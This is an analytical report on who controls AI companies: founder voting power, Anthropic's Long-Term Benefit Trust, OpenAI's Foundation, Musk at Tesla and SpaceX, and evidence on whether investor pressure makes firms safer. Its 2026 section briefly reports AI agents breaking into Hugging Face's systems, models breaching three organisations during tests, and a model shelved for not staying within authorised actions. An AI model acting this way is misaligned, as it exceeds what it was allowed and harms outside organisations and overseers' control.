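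Time reports that many of Anthropic's investors and customers immediately asked Brian Israel, then the company's general counsel, whether what had happened at OpenAI could happen at Anthropic, and that he told them it could not. Amodei also said that Anthropic's checks and balances made it much harder. But in May 2024 the Trust chose only one of Anthropic's five directors, and it now chooses four of seven. The directors it chooses have the legal power that OpenAI's board had, and they might meet the same resistance. Anthropic's employees own stock, its founders hold a majority of the general vote, and its partners include Amazon and Google, which could easily afford to hire a departing team.

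### Musk's demand for votes at Tesla

Musk's leverage at Tesla also came from being hard to replace, but he used it to ask for votes in advance. In January 2024, when he already had his own AI company, xAI, he wrote that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes. Without that share, he said, he would prefer to build products outside Tesla.

Tesla could not easily replace Elon Musk, and it had no special voting shares to give him. Musk said the company had studied giving him extra votes and found that it could increase his control only by issuing him more stock. In 2025, Mint reports, shareholders approved a pay package that includes voting shares and could be worth more than $1 trillion if he meets its targets.

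The shareholders could have refused, and they may have judged that keeping Musk was worth giving him the shares. But some of them must have considered what he would do if they refused. A chief executive who can take a company's most promising business to another company he owns has a bargaining advantage that an ordinary employee lacks. Musk will also keep the shares and their votes after that advantage is gone, for instance if Tesla someday finds a better leader for its AI work.

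Musk also gave a safety reason. Testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, he said he wanted more control at Tesla to prevent something like the film *The Terminator*. In the same case, Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had refused equity in a for-profit OpenAI unless he also had control. They were his opponents in court, and the jury rejected the case because he had sued too late, so the verdict does not settle whose account is right. Musk may sincerely fear AI and want control, but his fear does not show that he is the safest person to have that control.

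Musk offered a reasonable standard on a Tesla earnings call in July 2025. He wanted enough control to steer the company, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy". At SpaceX, no one but Musk has the power to remove him, so the company fails that standard.

### Signs of entrenchment

Some signs are in the charter, and others appear only when a board disagrees with its leader. A reviewer can look for these:

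- The charter names the leader, or lets a class of shares that the leader controls block a dismissal.
- The special votes have no end date, or end only through events that the leader can postpone.
- Nobody outside the company knows who would inherit or direct the votes if the leader died.
- The board cannot name a person who could take over tomorrow.
- Directors who oppose the leader soon leave, and their replacements arrive with the leader's approval.
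- The leader spends long periods on other businesses, and the board neither objects nor reduces the leader's pay.
- The leader asks for more control in return for keeping valuable work inside the company.
- Important staff, lenders or partners have said that they would leave with the leader, or have contracts that let them.

The first two signs are the easiest to check, but neither would have been present in Altman's case in 2023. The last would have been a better warning, and a director could have looked for it by asking senior staff and reading the contract with Microsoft.

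Long tenure alone is weak evidence that a leader can't be removed, because the leader may simply be good at the job. A better test is to compare how the board treats the leader and other executives after similar failures. If a division head loses their job over a missed safety deadline but the chief executive faces no consequences, the reviewer should ask the directors why.

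## Judging what investor pressure would do for safety

Leaders whom nobody can remove are free to ignore their investors. Whether that helps or harms the public depends on what the investors would have asked for. They might want the company to fix a dangerous product before it leads to lawsuits, or to start selling it sooner.

### The case for leaving founders alone

In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), law professors Goshen and Hamdani argue that the law should protect a founder's control as well as the shareholders who lack it. They say founders value control because it lets them pursue a vision, meaning any business strategy the founder genuinely believes will earn more than the market return. Outsiders often can't tell what such a strategy is worth until it has worked or failed, so they may stop it too early.

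Goshen and Hamdani point out that when such a plan succeeds, every investor gains in proportion to their shares. They therefore see control mainly as a way to make the company more valuable rather than to take a larger part of its value.

Anthropic makes a different argument, warning in its filing that its mission may lead to decisions that cost shareholders money, some of which they may never recover. Goshen and Hamdani's theory covers a safety delay only if the founder expects it to eventually be profitable, perhaps because customers will trust the company more. The theory gives no reason to protect a delay that only spares outsiders from harm. Anthropic's argument therefore also depends on its founders and trustees weighing that harm better than its shareholders would.

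Neither argument distinguishes good founders from bad ones. A founder who sincerely but wrongly believes that a model is safe gets the same protection as one who sincerely and correctly believes that it is dangerous.

### The case for letting investors push

Investors can stop a leader from wasting money on a project that mostly serves the leader's ego. *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) warns that a founder who is also chief executive may pursue a "costly, fanciful vision" that increases the founder's personal impact but exposes the company to too much risk. Investors can also object to a scandal that an insulated leader would wait out. If a chatbot produces sexual images of real people, advertisers may leave and victims may sue, so even a shareholder who cares only about money has a reason to want the problem fixed.

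But the same essay says that hedge funds, which earn a cut of their clients' gains, also have strong incentives to take high risks. Shifting control from a reckless founder to an impatient fund therefore might not improve safety.

The two sides disagree more about how much of the harm a company has to pay for than about investors' motives. Investors will usually want a company to be careful if it pays promptly for most of the damage it does, but they will profit from carelessness if it pays late or not at all. Evidence on this comes from chemical companies, power plants and banks.

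### DuPont's incinerator

For six decades DuPont released PFOA, a toxic chemical used to make Teflon, into the air and water around its plant in West Virginia. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses thousands of internal documents to reconstruct what the company's executives knew and what releasing it was worth to them.

In May 1984, DuPont executives met at headquarters to discuss PFOA. The company already knew that the chemical was toxic and built up in human blood, and it had just found it in local tap water. The executives could stop using PFOA, keep using it and burn the waste, or keep using it and do nothing. They understood that the medical and legal departments favoured stopping. They chose to do nothing about the emissions, and the company later more than doubled production.

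Shapira and Zingales put a 1984 value on each part of the decision.

| What was at stake | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| DuPont's future profits from using PFOA | About $1,100 million |
| Cost of building and running an incinerator | $18.8 million |
| Harm to the health of people living nearby | $369 million |
| Legal penalties that DuPont eventually paid | About $100 million |

The estimate of harm is deliberately low. It covers only the 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts and only six diseases, and leaves out environmental damage. Even by this estimate, the incinerator would have cost about a twentieth of the harm it was meant to prevent.

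For shareholders, the incinerator was worth its $18.8 million cost only if the chance of DuPont getting caught and paying $100 million in penalties was above 19%. Shapira and Zingales doubt that the executives thought the chance was that high, because DuPont was caught only after a series of unlikely events. For example, the farmers who first sued found a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew what to look for in their files.

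At a 19% chance of detection, DuPont could expect to pay about five cents for each dollar of harm. This report's invented example of a leader who goes ahead with a harmful but profitable release happens to use the same five-cent weight.

The penalties were a weak deterrent mainly because they came late. DuPont paid its largest settlement, $670 million, in 2017. Discounted to 1984 at the 9.8% rate that Shapira and Zingales use, it was worth only about $31 million. A smaller package from 2005, worth about $457 million including a health study and medical monitoring, was worth twice as much in 1984 because it came 12 years sooner. If DuPont had owed the full $1.1 billion of penalties at once, the incinerator would have been worth building if the chance of detection was above about 2%.

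Giving investors more power would probably not have helped DuPont's neighbours. The company had a distinguished board and scored well on governance. Most of its directors took part in a bonus plan tied to earnings, and some of the outside directors represented large shareholders. The directors therefore already had good reasons to protect shareholder value, and polluting was probably better for shareholder value. A leader with the freedom to lose a little money could have bought the incinerator for less than a fifth of one year's profit from the chemical.

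This evidence comes from one company, which Shapira and Zingales chose because its reputation made such conduct unlikely. They can't show what odds the executives assumed, and the documents show uncertainty about the chemical's effects more than a conscious decision to hurt people. The 19% figure also leaves out damage to DuPont's reputation. If the executives had expected that damage to cost another $100 million, the incinerator would have paid for itself at odds of about 9%.

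Shapira and Zingales conclude that reputation deters companies when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, and fails when harm is delayed, dispersed and uncertain. Some AI harms are of the first kind. When a chatbot insults customers or deletes a client's files, people notice the same day and know whom to blame. But if a model makes it slightly easier for many people to commit fraud, or helps someone design a weapon years later, people may never trace the harm to the company. Investor pressure should be useful against the first kind of harm and weak, or even counterproductive, against the second.

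Such gaps also occur outside pollution. *Production and Externalities* (Chen and Wittry, 2026) gives the example of drug companies that market opioids aggressively, causing addiction and deaths whose cost far exceeds anything the companies may have to pay.

### Who owns the cleaner power plants

We can't tell from DuPont's story whether a different kind of owner would have behaved better. *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) compares owners by matching US companies' financial records with the Environmental Protection Agency's data on greenhouse gases from 2007 to 2016. Greenhouse gases are a useful test because the polluter bears very little of the harm.

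They sorted companies into three groups: publicly traded, owned by private equity firms, and independent private. After controlling for industry, state, size and debt, the independent private companies emitted about 33% less than the publicly traded ones, and 72% less among the largest emitters. The independent companies were also less likely to face penalties from the agency. Companies owned by private equity firms did not differ reliably from publicly traded ones.

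One would expect this pattern if freedom from outside investors makes owners more responsible. Shive and Forster mention a theory of "amoral drift", in which shareholders with tiny stakes feel little personal responsibility for what their company does, while the few owners of a private company feel more.

But the size of the difference is uncertain. Before the adjustments, publicly traded companies emitted less per dollar of revenue. When Shive and Forster compared individual plants instead of whole companies, the 33% gap shrank to about 8%, though the gap among the largest emitters remained. Only about one in twelve of the companies with emissions data was independent and private, and some of those were cooperatives owned by their customers, who are very different from a technology founder with ten votes a share.

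The results among publicly traded companies complicate the case for insulation. Companies with more mutual fund owners emitted less, as did those with larger boards. Companies whose share prices reacted more strongly to earnings news, which Shive and Forster treat as a sign of short-term pressure, emitted more. The effect of investor pressure therefore seems to depend on which investors apply it and what they want.

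Shive and Forster also looked at measures that protect managers from shareholders. Neither staggered boards nor poison pills, which make a hostile takeover extremely expensive, had a clear link with emissions. Companies that promised executives a large payment if they lost their jobs in a takeover emitted more. If job security by itself made managers more careful about harming outsiders, companies with these protections should have emitted less.

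### Banks with strong owners

Bank failures resemble an AI disaster more than steady pollution does, because they are rare and can do harm far beyond the bank itself. A bank's shareholders keep the profits from a successful gamble, but depositors, governments and other banks bear much of the loss from a failed one.

In *Bank Governance, Regulation and Risk Taking*, Laeven and Levine (2009) compared banks in 48 countries. They measured each bank's risk by comparing the fall in profits it could absorb with how much its profits normally varied. Banks took more risk where shareholders had more power over managers, particularly where a large owner held a substantial economic stake. Managers tend to be more cautious because they lose their jobs if the bank fails and gain less than shareholders if a gamble succeeds.

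In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) asked whether US banks did better in the 2008 crisis if their chief executives' financial interests had been closely aligned with those of shareholders. They found no evidence that such banks did better and some evidence that they did worse. The chief executives hadn't sold their shares in advance and lost heavily too, so they had apparently misjudged the danger rather than simply passing it on to others.

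Both studies are a reason not to treat alignment with shareholders as a safety measure, but they support founder control less than they might appear to. The powerful owner in Laeven and Levine's data is a controller with a lot of money in the company, which fits Musk better than a dispersed crowd of investors. And someone else should be able to overrule a chief executive who loses a fortune through honest misjudgement.

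### Investors who own a little of everything

Most shareholders today own shares in hundreds or thousands of companies, usually through funds. Armour and Gordon (2013), in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value*, argue that this changes what they want from a large bank, because they would lose money throughout their portfolios if its failure dragged down the rest of the economy. Managers and other controllers, who have more of their wealth in the bank itself, don't bear those losses in the same way. Armour and Gordon would therefore make the directors and officers of such banks personally liable more often than those of other companies.

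The same reasoning can apply to AI. Suppose a release adds $10 billion to the developer's value but costs other companies $30 billion, for example through cyberattacks. A founder with 13% of the developer and no other investments gains $1.3 billion. An investor with 0.1% of every company gains $10 million on the developer and loses $30 million on the rest, so the investor would want to stop the release.

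Small shareholders may also care more about harm that never appears in any share price. In Kwok, Spiro and van Benthem (2025), in *Firm Ownership and Pollution*, a shareholder suffers from pollution as an ordinary citizen but pays for preventing it in proportion to the shares they own. Suppose prevention costs the company *C*, and would avoid harm *H* that falls equally on *N* people. A shareholder who owns a fraction *s* of the company pays *sC* and is spared *H*/*N*, so they will support prevention if

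*C* < *H*/(*sN*).

When *s* is 1/*N*, the shareholder wants the company to spend up to the full amount of the harm to prevent it, as the public would. The larger the stake, the less the shareholder wants the company to spend. In a country of 340 million people, a shareholder with 13% of the company would want it to spend at most about $23 to prevent $1 billion of harm. A shareholder with one hundred-millionth of the company, a stake worth about $5,000 at Meta in 2022, would want it to spend up to almost $300 million.

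The first figure is unrealistically low because the model leaves out concern for strangers, and a founder who has it will spend far more than $23. But the calculation shows how little a large owner would spend out of self-interest alone, and therefore how much the public depends on the founder's character. Kwok and colleagues' prediction that small shareholders vote for cleaner companies is theoretical, and it matters only where those votes can decide the outcome.

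There is some evidence that diversified owners reduce harm. In a study of US toxic releases from 1987 to 2019, Qiaozhi Ye found that a plant tended to release fewer chemicals when its parent company shared large institutional owners with other firms near the plant. Ye compared plants with the same parent, so the result wasn't just due to those owners choosing cleaner companies. Ye reached the same conclusion using mergers between financial institutions, which changed ownership for unrelated reasons. Mutual funds with more money invested around a plant were also more likely to vote for environmental proposals at its parent.

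Pollution that hurts the factory next door is a favourable case for investor pressure, because an investor who owns both companies can see the loss. Much of the harm from AI would fall on people instead of companies. If a chatbot makes a teenager's depression worse, hardly any of the harm shows up in an index fund's returns. A model that puts many people out of work could even raise profits across the portfolio.

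Diversification can also make investors want more risk. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) points out that diversified investors encourage each company to gamble for high returns, because they can afford for one to fail. They should object only to gambles that would hurt many of their companies at once. At an AI developer, such investors might welcome an expensive bet on an unproven model and oppose a release that could disable other companies' computers. A founder whose entire wealth is in the developer might have the opposite preferences.

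### How a Delaware court answered

In 2022 James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, tried to turn this theory into a legal duty by suing Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's other directors and its former chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg. He argued that most of Meta's public shareholders are diversified, so directors who owe duties to "stockholders" must consider how their decisions affect the whole economy. He also argued that Zuckerberg's huge investment in one company gave him a conflict of interest with those diversified shareholders.

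His complaint relied on internal Meta documents that the Wall Street Journal had published in 2021. Meta's research had found that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. He alleged that the company took no action because young users were vital to its revenue, and that Zuckerberg had refused changes to Facebook's algorithm that would have reduced harm but also lowered engagement.

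In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024) assumed that these allegations were true, as a judge must at that stage, but dismissed the case. Under Delaware law, directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in the company they direct. Zuckerberg's large stake therefore created no legal conflict of interest, since it gave him a reason to increase Meta's value, as his duty required.

Laster took the problem of external harm seriously but thought company law was the wrong way to address it. If Delaware ordered companies to protect the whole economy, they could incorporate in another state. He pointed to regulation, which Delaware directors may not break for profit no matter how small the fine, because "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". Under this rule, DuPont's directors would have been disloyal if they had knowingly broken the law because the penalty was small. The rule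 does not cover harm that no law yet forbids, which is a large gap in AI.

He also challenged McRitchie's theory with an argument from the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock. An investor who owns shares in every competitor in an industry gains if they all produce less and charge more, although customers lose. Common owners of AI developers might want them to stop racing each other, which could leave more time for safety testing, but might also want them to agree on higher prices.

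Laster described three ways a company could write a duty to diversified investors into its charter. It could narrow its purpose, limit its directors' powers or redirect their duties. He modeled the third on the statute for public benefit corporations, a form that both Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted. But at a company with a controller, a new charter term needs the controller's votes, so at Meta, Zuckerberg would have to agree to the restriction.

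Gordon (2023) asked why directors may run a company to suit a controller but not to suit diversified investors. According to the 2024 essay on the Meta case, a court can't force directors to serve diversified investors, but directors are still free to choose to. The decision would not stop Meta's board from giving up revenue to protect teenagers, as long as the board could connect that choice to the company's long-term interests. This makes it hard for Zuckerberg to blame the law for a harmful choice.

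### Counting the votes at Meta

Meta's investors have also tried resolutions. At the 2022 annual meeting, the board opposed four proposals about the kinds of harm in McRitchie's complaint. One was for a report on how the company's pursuit of profit affected society and its own diversified shareholders. The others were about mental health, the risks of the metaverse, and advertising. The board replied that Meta was spending $5 billion on safety. McRitchie noted that the company had spent $44 billion on share buybacks in 2021.

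The published result of such a vote understates outside investors' support because it includes Zuckerberg's own votes. Laster's opinion gives enough information to remove them. Zuckerberg had 350 million shares with ten votes each, or 3,500 million votes. Those shares were 13.6% of the stock, so Meta had about 2,570 million shares. If everyone else's shares carried one vote each, the other shareholders had about 2,220 million votes, or 39% of the total.

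A proposal he opposed could therefore win every outside vote and still lose by 39% to 61%. Dividing such a proposal's published percentage by the outsiders' share of the votes cast gives its support among outsiders. That share is smaller than 39% if some outsiders don't vote, so the table also shows the result if only three-quarters of them do.

| Published support | Outside support, everyone votes | Outside support, three-quarters vote |
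|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 31% |
| 15% | 39% | 46% |
| 20% | 51% | 62% |
| 30% | 77% | 93% |

A child-safety proposal that gets only 20% of the vote has still won most of the votes cast by outside shareholders. A proposal to give every share one vote that gets 30% has won more than three-quarters of them. Repeating this calculation for a later meeting requires the new share count and the turnout, which is in the company's report of the result.

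A majority of outside votes for a child-safety proposal would be good evidence that Zuckerberg's control blocks a request that could reduce harm, but it wouldn't show that Meta would have become safer without him. Most of these proposals ask for a report, and an investor can support a report without wanting to give up any profit. In *Investor Preferences and Corporate Behavior*, Fox and Patel (2024) seriously doubt that shareholder votes can make companies act on investors' social preferences, because managers make the decisions and shareholders influence them only indirectly. In the theory of Döttling, Levit and colleagues (2024), in *Voting on Public Goods*, voters who dislike what shareholders have pushed a company to do may also elect politicians who undo it.

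Meta reached a child-safety settlement in August 2026, almost five years after the Wall Street Journal's articles. A reviewer should judge the sum as DuPont's penalties were judged, by its value on the day of the original decision. At DuPont's discount rate, a dollar paid five years later costs a company 63 cents at the time of the decision, compared with about five cents for a dollar paid 33 years later. Zuckerberg bears about 13% of what Meta pays, so each dollar would have cost him roughly eight cents. The reviewer should also compare the sum with the revenue Meta would have lost by making its products safer, and check whether the settlement requires Meta to change those products or only to pay.

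Meta is the clearest case against the idea that insulated leaders protect the public. Its controller had a secure job, a company with $39 billion in annual profit and warnings from his own researchers, but if McRitchie's allegations are right, he still put engagement first.

### What AI leaders did with their freedom in 2026

AI company leaders have recently made several decisions that look expensive. In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, Reuters reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

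Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

In February, Anthropic had moved in the other direction. It rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what safeguards its models need, and removed a promise to pause development if those safeguards weren't ready. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

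Anthropic had no public shareholders in February, so they can't have forced the change. Its private investors may have wanted faster growth, but the new condition is about competitors. Special votes prevent shareholders from dismissing a founder, but customers can still choose a rival's better model. A founder who thinks the rival is less careful may conclude that slowing down would make the world more dangerous. If competition is the main pressure on these companies, changing who holds the votes will matter less than either side of the argument expects.

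The pauses are evidence that leaders sometimes accept delay, but share structure is a poor explanation for them, because the three companies that slowed down have very different structures. Zuckerberg controls Meta through his shares, a trust and seven founders divide control of Anthropic, and Altman has no controlling votes at OpenAI. A factor common to all three companies would explain the pauses better.

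Fear of the consequences is one possible explanation for OpenAI's pause in August, which came after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. That month, Anthropic also disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during tests. An ordinary board with impatient shareholders might also have paused to find out what had gone wrong, since another break-in could bring lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers. Investors and the public are most likely to want the same thing when harms are immediate and easy to trace, as these were.

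There is also almost nothing to compare these companies with. Alphabet, SpaceX and Meta all have shares with extra votes, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets ordinary shareholders choose most of the board. Nobody can observe what these companies would have done with one vote per share. The public record is also skewed, because companies have more reason to announce a pause than a skipped test.

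Better evidence would come from a decision in which the leader went against investors' wishes. A reviewer could ask for the board papers from the week of the decision, the company's own estimate of the revenue it would lose, and any letters from large investors. If investors objected to a safety delay and the leader went ahead with it, insulation from investors probably made the delay possible. If investors asked for the delay, the leader deserves less credit. It would also help to know how the same leader handled a danger that the press had not yet reported.

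### Investors who can say no without a vote

A founder with most of the votes still has to persuade someone to buy new shares. Investors who dislike how the founder runs the company can ask for a lower price or decline to invest.

The lower price may not hurt founders much. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion needs $50 billion. New investors would receive 4.8% of it. If they object to a planned safety delay and value the company at only $800 billion, they would receive 5.9%. Founders who began with 9% would end up with 8.5% instead of 8.6%. A founder could easily accept that difference for the sake of safety, or for an unrelated goal such as a Mars colony.

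A refusal to invest is far more serious for a company that can't pay its bills without new money. OpenAI's investors had this leverage when they wanted Altman back in 2023. An AI developer that spends more than it earns faces this pressure every time it raises money, and investors may make growth targets a condition of the deal. A leader with 60% of the votes can therefore have less freedom to delay a product than the chief executive of a very profitable company who has no special voting rights.

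A reviewer can estimate how much freedom a leader has by dividing the company's cash by the amount it loses each year. The $85 billion from SpaceX's listing would last about seven years if the company lost only the $1 billion a month that xAI was spending before the merger, though new data centres could use it up much faster. Meta has been able to pay for its plans from profits. If it starts selling Class C stock to pay for AI, Zuckerberg will have to care again about what investors think, even though that stock carries no votes.

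## Building a board that can refuse its leaders

Investors sometimes push an AI company towards caution and sometimes away from it. In either case, the board can refuse the company's leaders, since it can order the chief executive to hold back a model and, at most companies, dismiss a chief executive who doesn't comply. But directors need more than legal power to do this.

### What a refusal takes

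Someone other than the leader has to choose the directors, because a director who can lose a seat for opposing the leader has a reason to vote with the leader.

The directors also need information that doesn't come through the leader. Helen Toner has said that OpenAI's board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and a board can't stop a release it doesn't know about. Safety staff should be able to send test results straight to a director, and the board should have money to hire its own experts.

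A board's written authority determines which decisions belong to it. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it took ownership of the business but agreed that an independent board would look after the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling there. The independent board sued and the two sides settled, but the sale stood.

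Deadlines matter because a release often goes ahead if the board does nothing. If a model will be released on Friday unless the board objects, a director who wants another week of tests must find a majority by Thursday. Requiring the board's approval before release means that the people who want to release the model must find the majority instead.

A board that may have to dismiss its chief executive also needs a successor whom the staff are willing to work for, as OpenAI's directors learned in November 2023.

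### What controlled-company status waives

Nasdaq normally requires most of a listed company's directors to be independent, meaning they don't work for the company and have no relationship with it that would interfere with their judgement. Independent directors must also set the chief executive's pay and choose or recommend candidates for the board. A company can skip these rules if one person, group or other company holds more than half the votes for electing directors, but it must still have an audit committee of independent directors to oversee its accounts.

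According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic qualifies for the exemptions because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of its board. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) instead ties eligibility to the founders' special share, and notes that Anthropic issues that share just before the offering so that the exemptions apply from the moment of listing. If eligibility depends on the Trust, Anthropic would keep it even if the founders' share ended.

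At Anthropic, the exemption matters for the nominating and governance committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members include Daniela Amodei, who is the company's president, the chair of its board and the chief executive's sister. She can't keep the Trust's four choices off the board, since the Trust elects them directly. But a nominating committee often recommends who sits on a board's other committees, and Anthropic's board has a committee for safety and risk. A reviewer should check whether Anthropic's nominating committee makes those recommendations.

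SpaceX's status as a controlled company loosens the board rules for Musk, who already chooses most of the directors. Independent directors don't have to make up a majority of the board, set Musk's pay or pick candidates. The usual rules would probably keep Antonio Gracias, whose investment firm leases AI equipment to SpaceX, out of decisions on pay and nominations. A controlled company may still set up independent committees, as SpaceX did to consider a merger with Tesla, and it must disclose in its annual proxy statement which exemptions it uses.

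The waived rules would not have protected SpaceX's board from Musk. A director can meet Nasdaq's test of independence from the company and still depend on Musk's votes for the seat, so Musk could remove a committee of such directors whenever he chose.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Trust in 2023. According to The Legal 500, the Trust was the only controller in the first confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus, because the founders' special share did not appear until a later draft.

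The Trust influences Claude through a series of appointments. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, and the trustees now elect their own successors to one-year terms. The Trust has five seats, and no trustee may have a financial stake in the company. Together the trustees hold one Class T share, which lets them elect and remove four of the seven directors. The directors supervise the executives, who decide how to build and release the models.

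A few weeks before the public filing, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* who had chosen each director, based on the charter. The Trust had elected Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Of the other three directors, common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi.

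In April, Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees made up a majority of its board. When the business ethicist Ewan Kingston checked whether the Trust elected most of the board, as Anthropic had promised, he answered "Kinda". The majority lasted only until Kreps left, leaving three Trust appointees and three other directors. The charter gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie.

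That empty seat could easily have decided a vote. Suppose Amodei wants to release a model, each Trust director independently has an 80% chance of voting to delay it, and each other director except Amodei has a 10% chance. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on one seat and on what happens in a tie.

| Board | Chance of a delay |
|---|---|
| Four Trust directors out of seven | 49% |
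| One Trust seat empty, chief executive breaks ties | 10% |
| One Trust seat empty, a tie blocks the release | 59% |
| Five Trust directors out of seven | 76% |

Real directors hear the same evidence and talk to each other. If the Trust's directors always voted together, a full board would delay the model 80% of the time, and a board with the empty seat and the chief executive's deciding vote would delay it only 15% of the time. A reviewer should therefore check whether all four seats are full and whether the charter that took effect at the listing kept the deciding vote. The version of the charter that loops read barred the chief executive from using that vote when he had a conflict of interest, so he presumably could not have used it to save his own job.

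Anthropic's prospectus gives the Trust and its trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The trustees can advise and can change the directors. Anthropic must also warn the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The warning gives the Trust a chance to act through its directors, but the Trust can't veto the action. Releasing a product to customers may not require a warning.

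### Who can overrule the Trust

Critics make two main complaints about the Trust: that it depends on the founders and that other people can override it.

The first complaint has some basis. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' part in choosing the first trustees might help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called selecting five people to oversee such important decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders' influence should weaken as trustees choose their own successors, but people often choose successors like themselves.

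The second complaint concerns the Trust's terms. Under the charter that loops read, converting the Class T share into ordinary stock requires the Trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholder. Any way to bypass the trustees must therefore be in a separate trust agreement, which was not public in early October. According to a paper on the two companies' structures described by Fortune (2026), a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can terminate the Trust. After the prospectus came out, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

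Anthropic has defended the override since it announced the Trust in 2023. It called the design experimental and said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent if something went wrong. The required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. The override is a reasonable way to hold trustees accountable, since they elect each other and would otherwise answer to almost nobody. But it does little for the public if the people who can use it also want to release the model.

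Before the listing, some critics worried that an activist investor could buy enough shares to end the Trust and replace the managers with people who cared only about profit. The founders' special share makes that harder if the override counts general votes, because an activist who bought every publicly held Class A share would still need the founders' votes. If the override counts economic ownership, Amazon and Google would have much more influence over it, because together they own 28% of the company.

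According to Anthropic's prospectus, the Trust elects a majority of the board, the founders control the general vote, and neither power shrinks when the company issues more shares. Anthropic also warns investors that the interests of the Trust and the founders may differ from their own, UA.News reports. The prospectus doesn't clearly specify who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Frazier said he had not seen "any explicit mandate" that executives defer to the board.

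Companies normally attach important governance contracts to a registration statement, so a reviewer should check the exhibits to Anthropic's final filing for the trust agreement and the Voting Agreement, to which the Trust is a party. According to loops, the Voting Agreement might bind the Trust to choose directors in certain ways. The documents should also show who must approve the fourth director, what majority can override the Trust, whose votes count towards that majority, and on what grounds a trustee can lose their position.

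Mowshowitz instead criticizes the Trust because it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its directors' backgrounds support this, since none of the three it had in October made a career in AI safety. But Narasimhan runs a company that has to satisfy regulators before it can sell a drug, which is useful experience for deciding whether a model is ready to release. The board may manage with directors like him if it also has its own technical advisers.

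### The OpenAI Foundation

Like Anthropic's trustees, the OpenAI Foundation's directors elect their own successors. But they have wider powers over the business, because they can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's commercial company. The Foundation holds this power through its Class N stock and confirmed it in a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured.

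The memorandum explicitly authorizes the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee to require changes to safety procedures. Stokel-Walker reports that the committee can also halt the release of a model, even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general, who reviewed the same restructuring, announced that the commercial company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety and security matters. Directors of a public benefit corporation would normally weigh both.

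On paper, OpenAI's arrangement is clearer than anything at Anthropic, because OpenAI has named a committee, given it power over a particular decision and told the directors what they may consider.

The chief executive still decides first. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can intervene only if it finds out about the problem in time and is willing to contradict a decision the chief executive has already made.

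Many of the same people sit on both boards. When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, were also directors of the commercial company. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote.

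Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the final settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she thinks that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation's 26% stake adds to the temptation. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a safety delay that cut its value by 2% would cost the Foundation $5.2 billion that it could have spent on charity.

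The overlap's one advantage is that a director who also sits on the commercial board will hear about a release early. OpenAI gets the same benefit more safely from Kolter and Christiano, who as observers learn what the directors learn without becoming responsible for the company's profits. A majority of directors like them would make the Foundation much more independent.

Aguilar and Bracy criticise the undefined phrase "safety and security decisions", which leaves the limits of the Foundation's authority open to dispute. The phrase surely covers a model that helps people build weapons, but it might not cover one that flatters lonely users until they stop seeing their friends, if executives call that a question of product quality. Whoever classifies the problem may therefore decide whether the committee gets to consider it.

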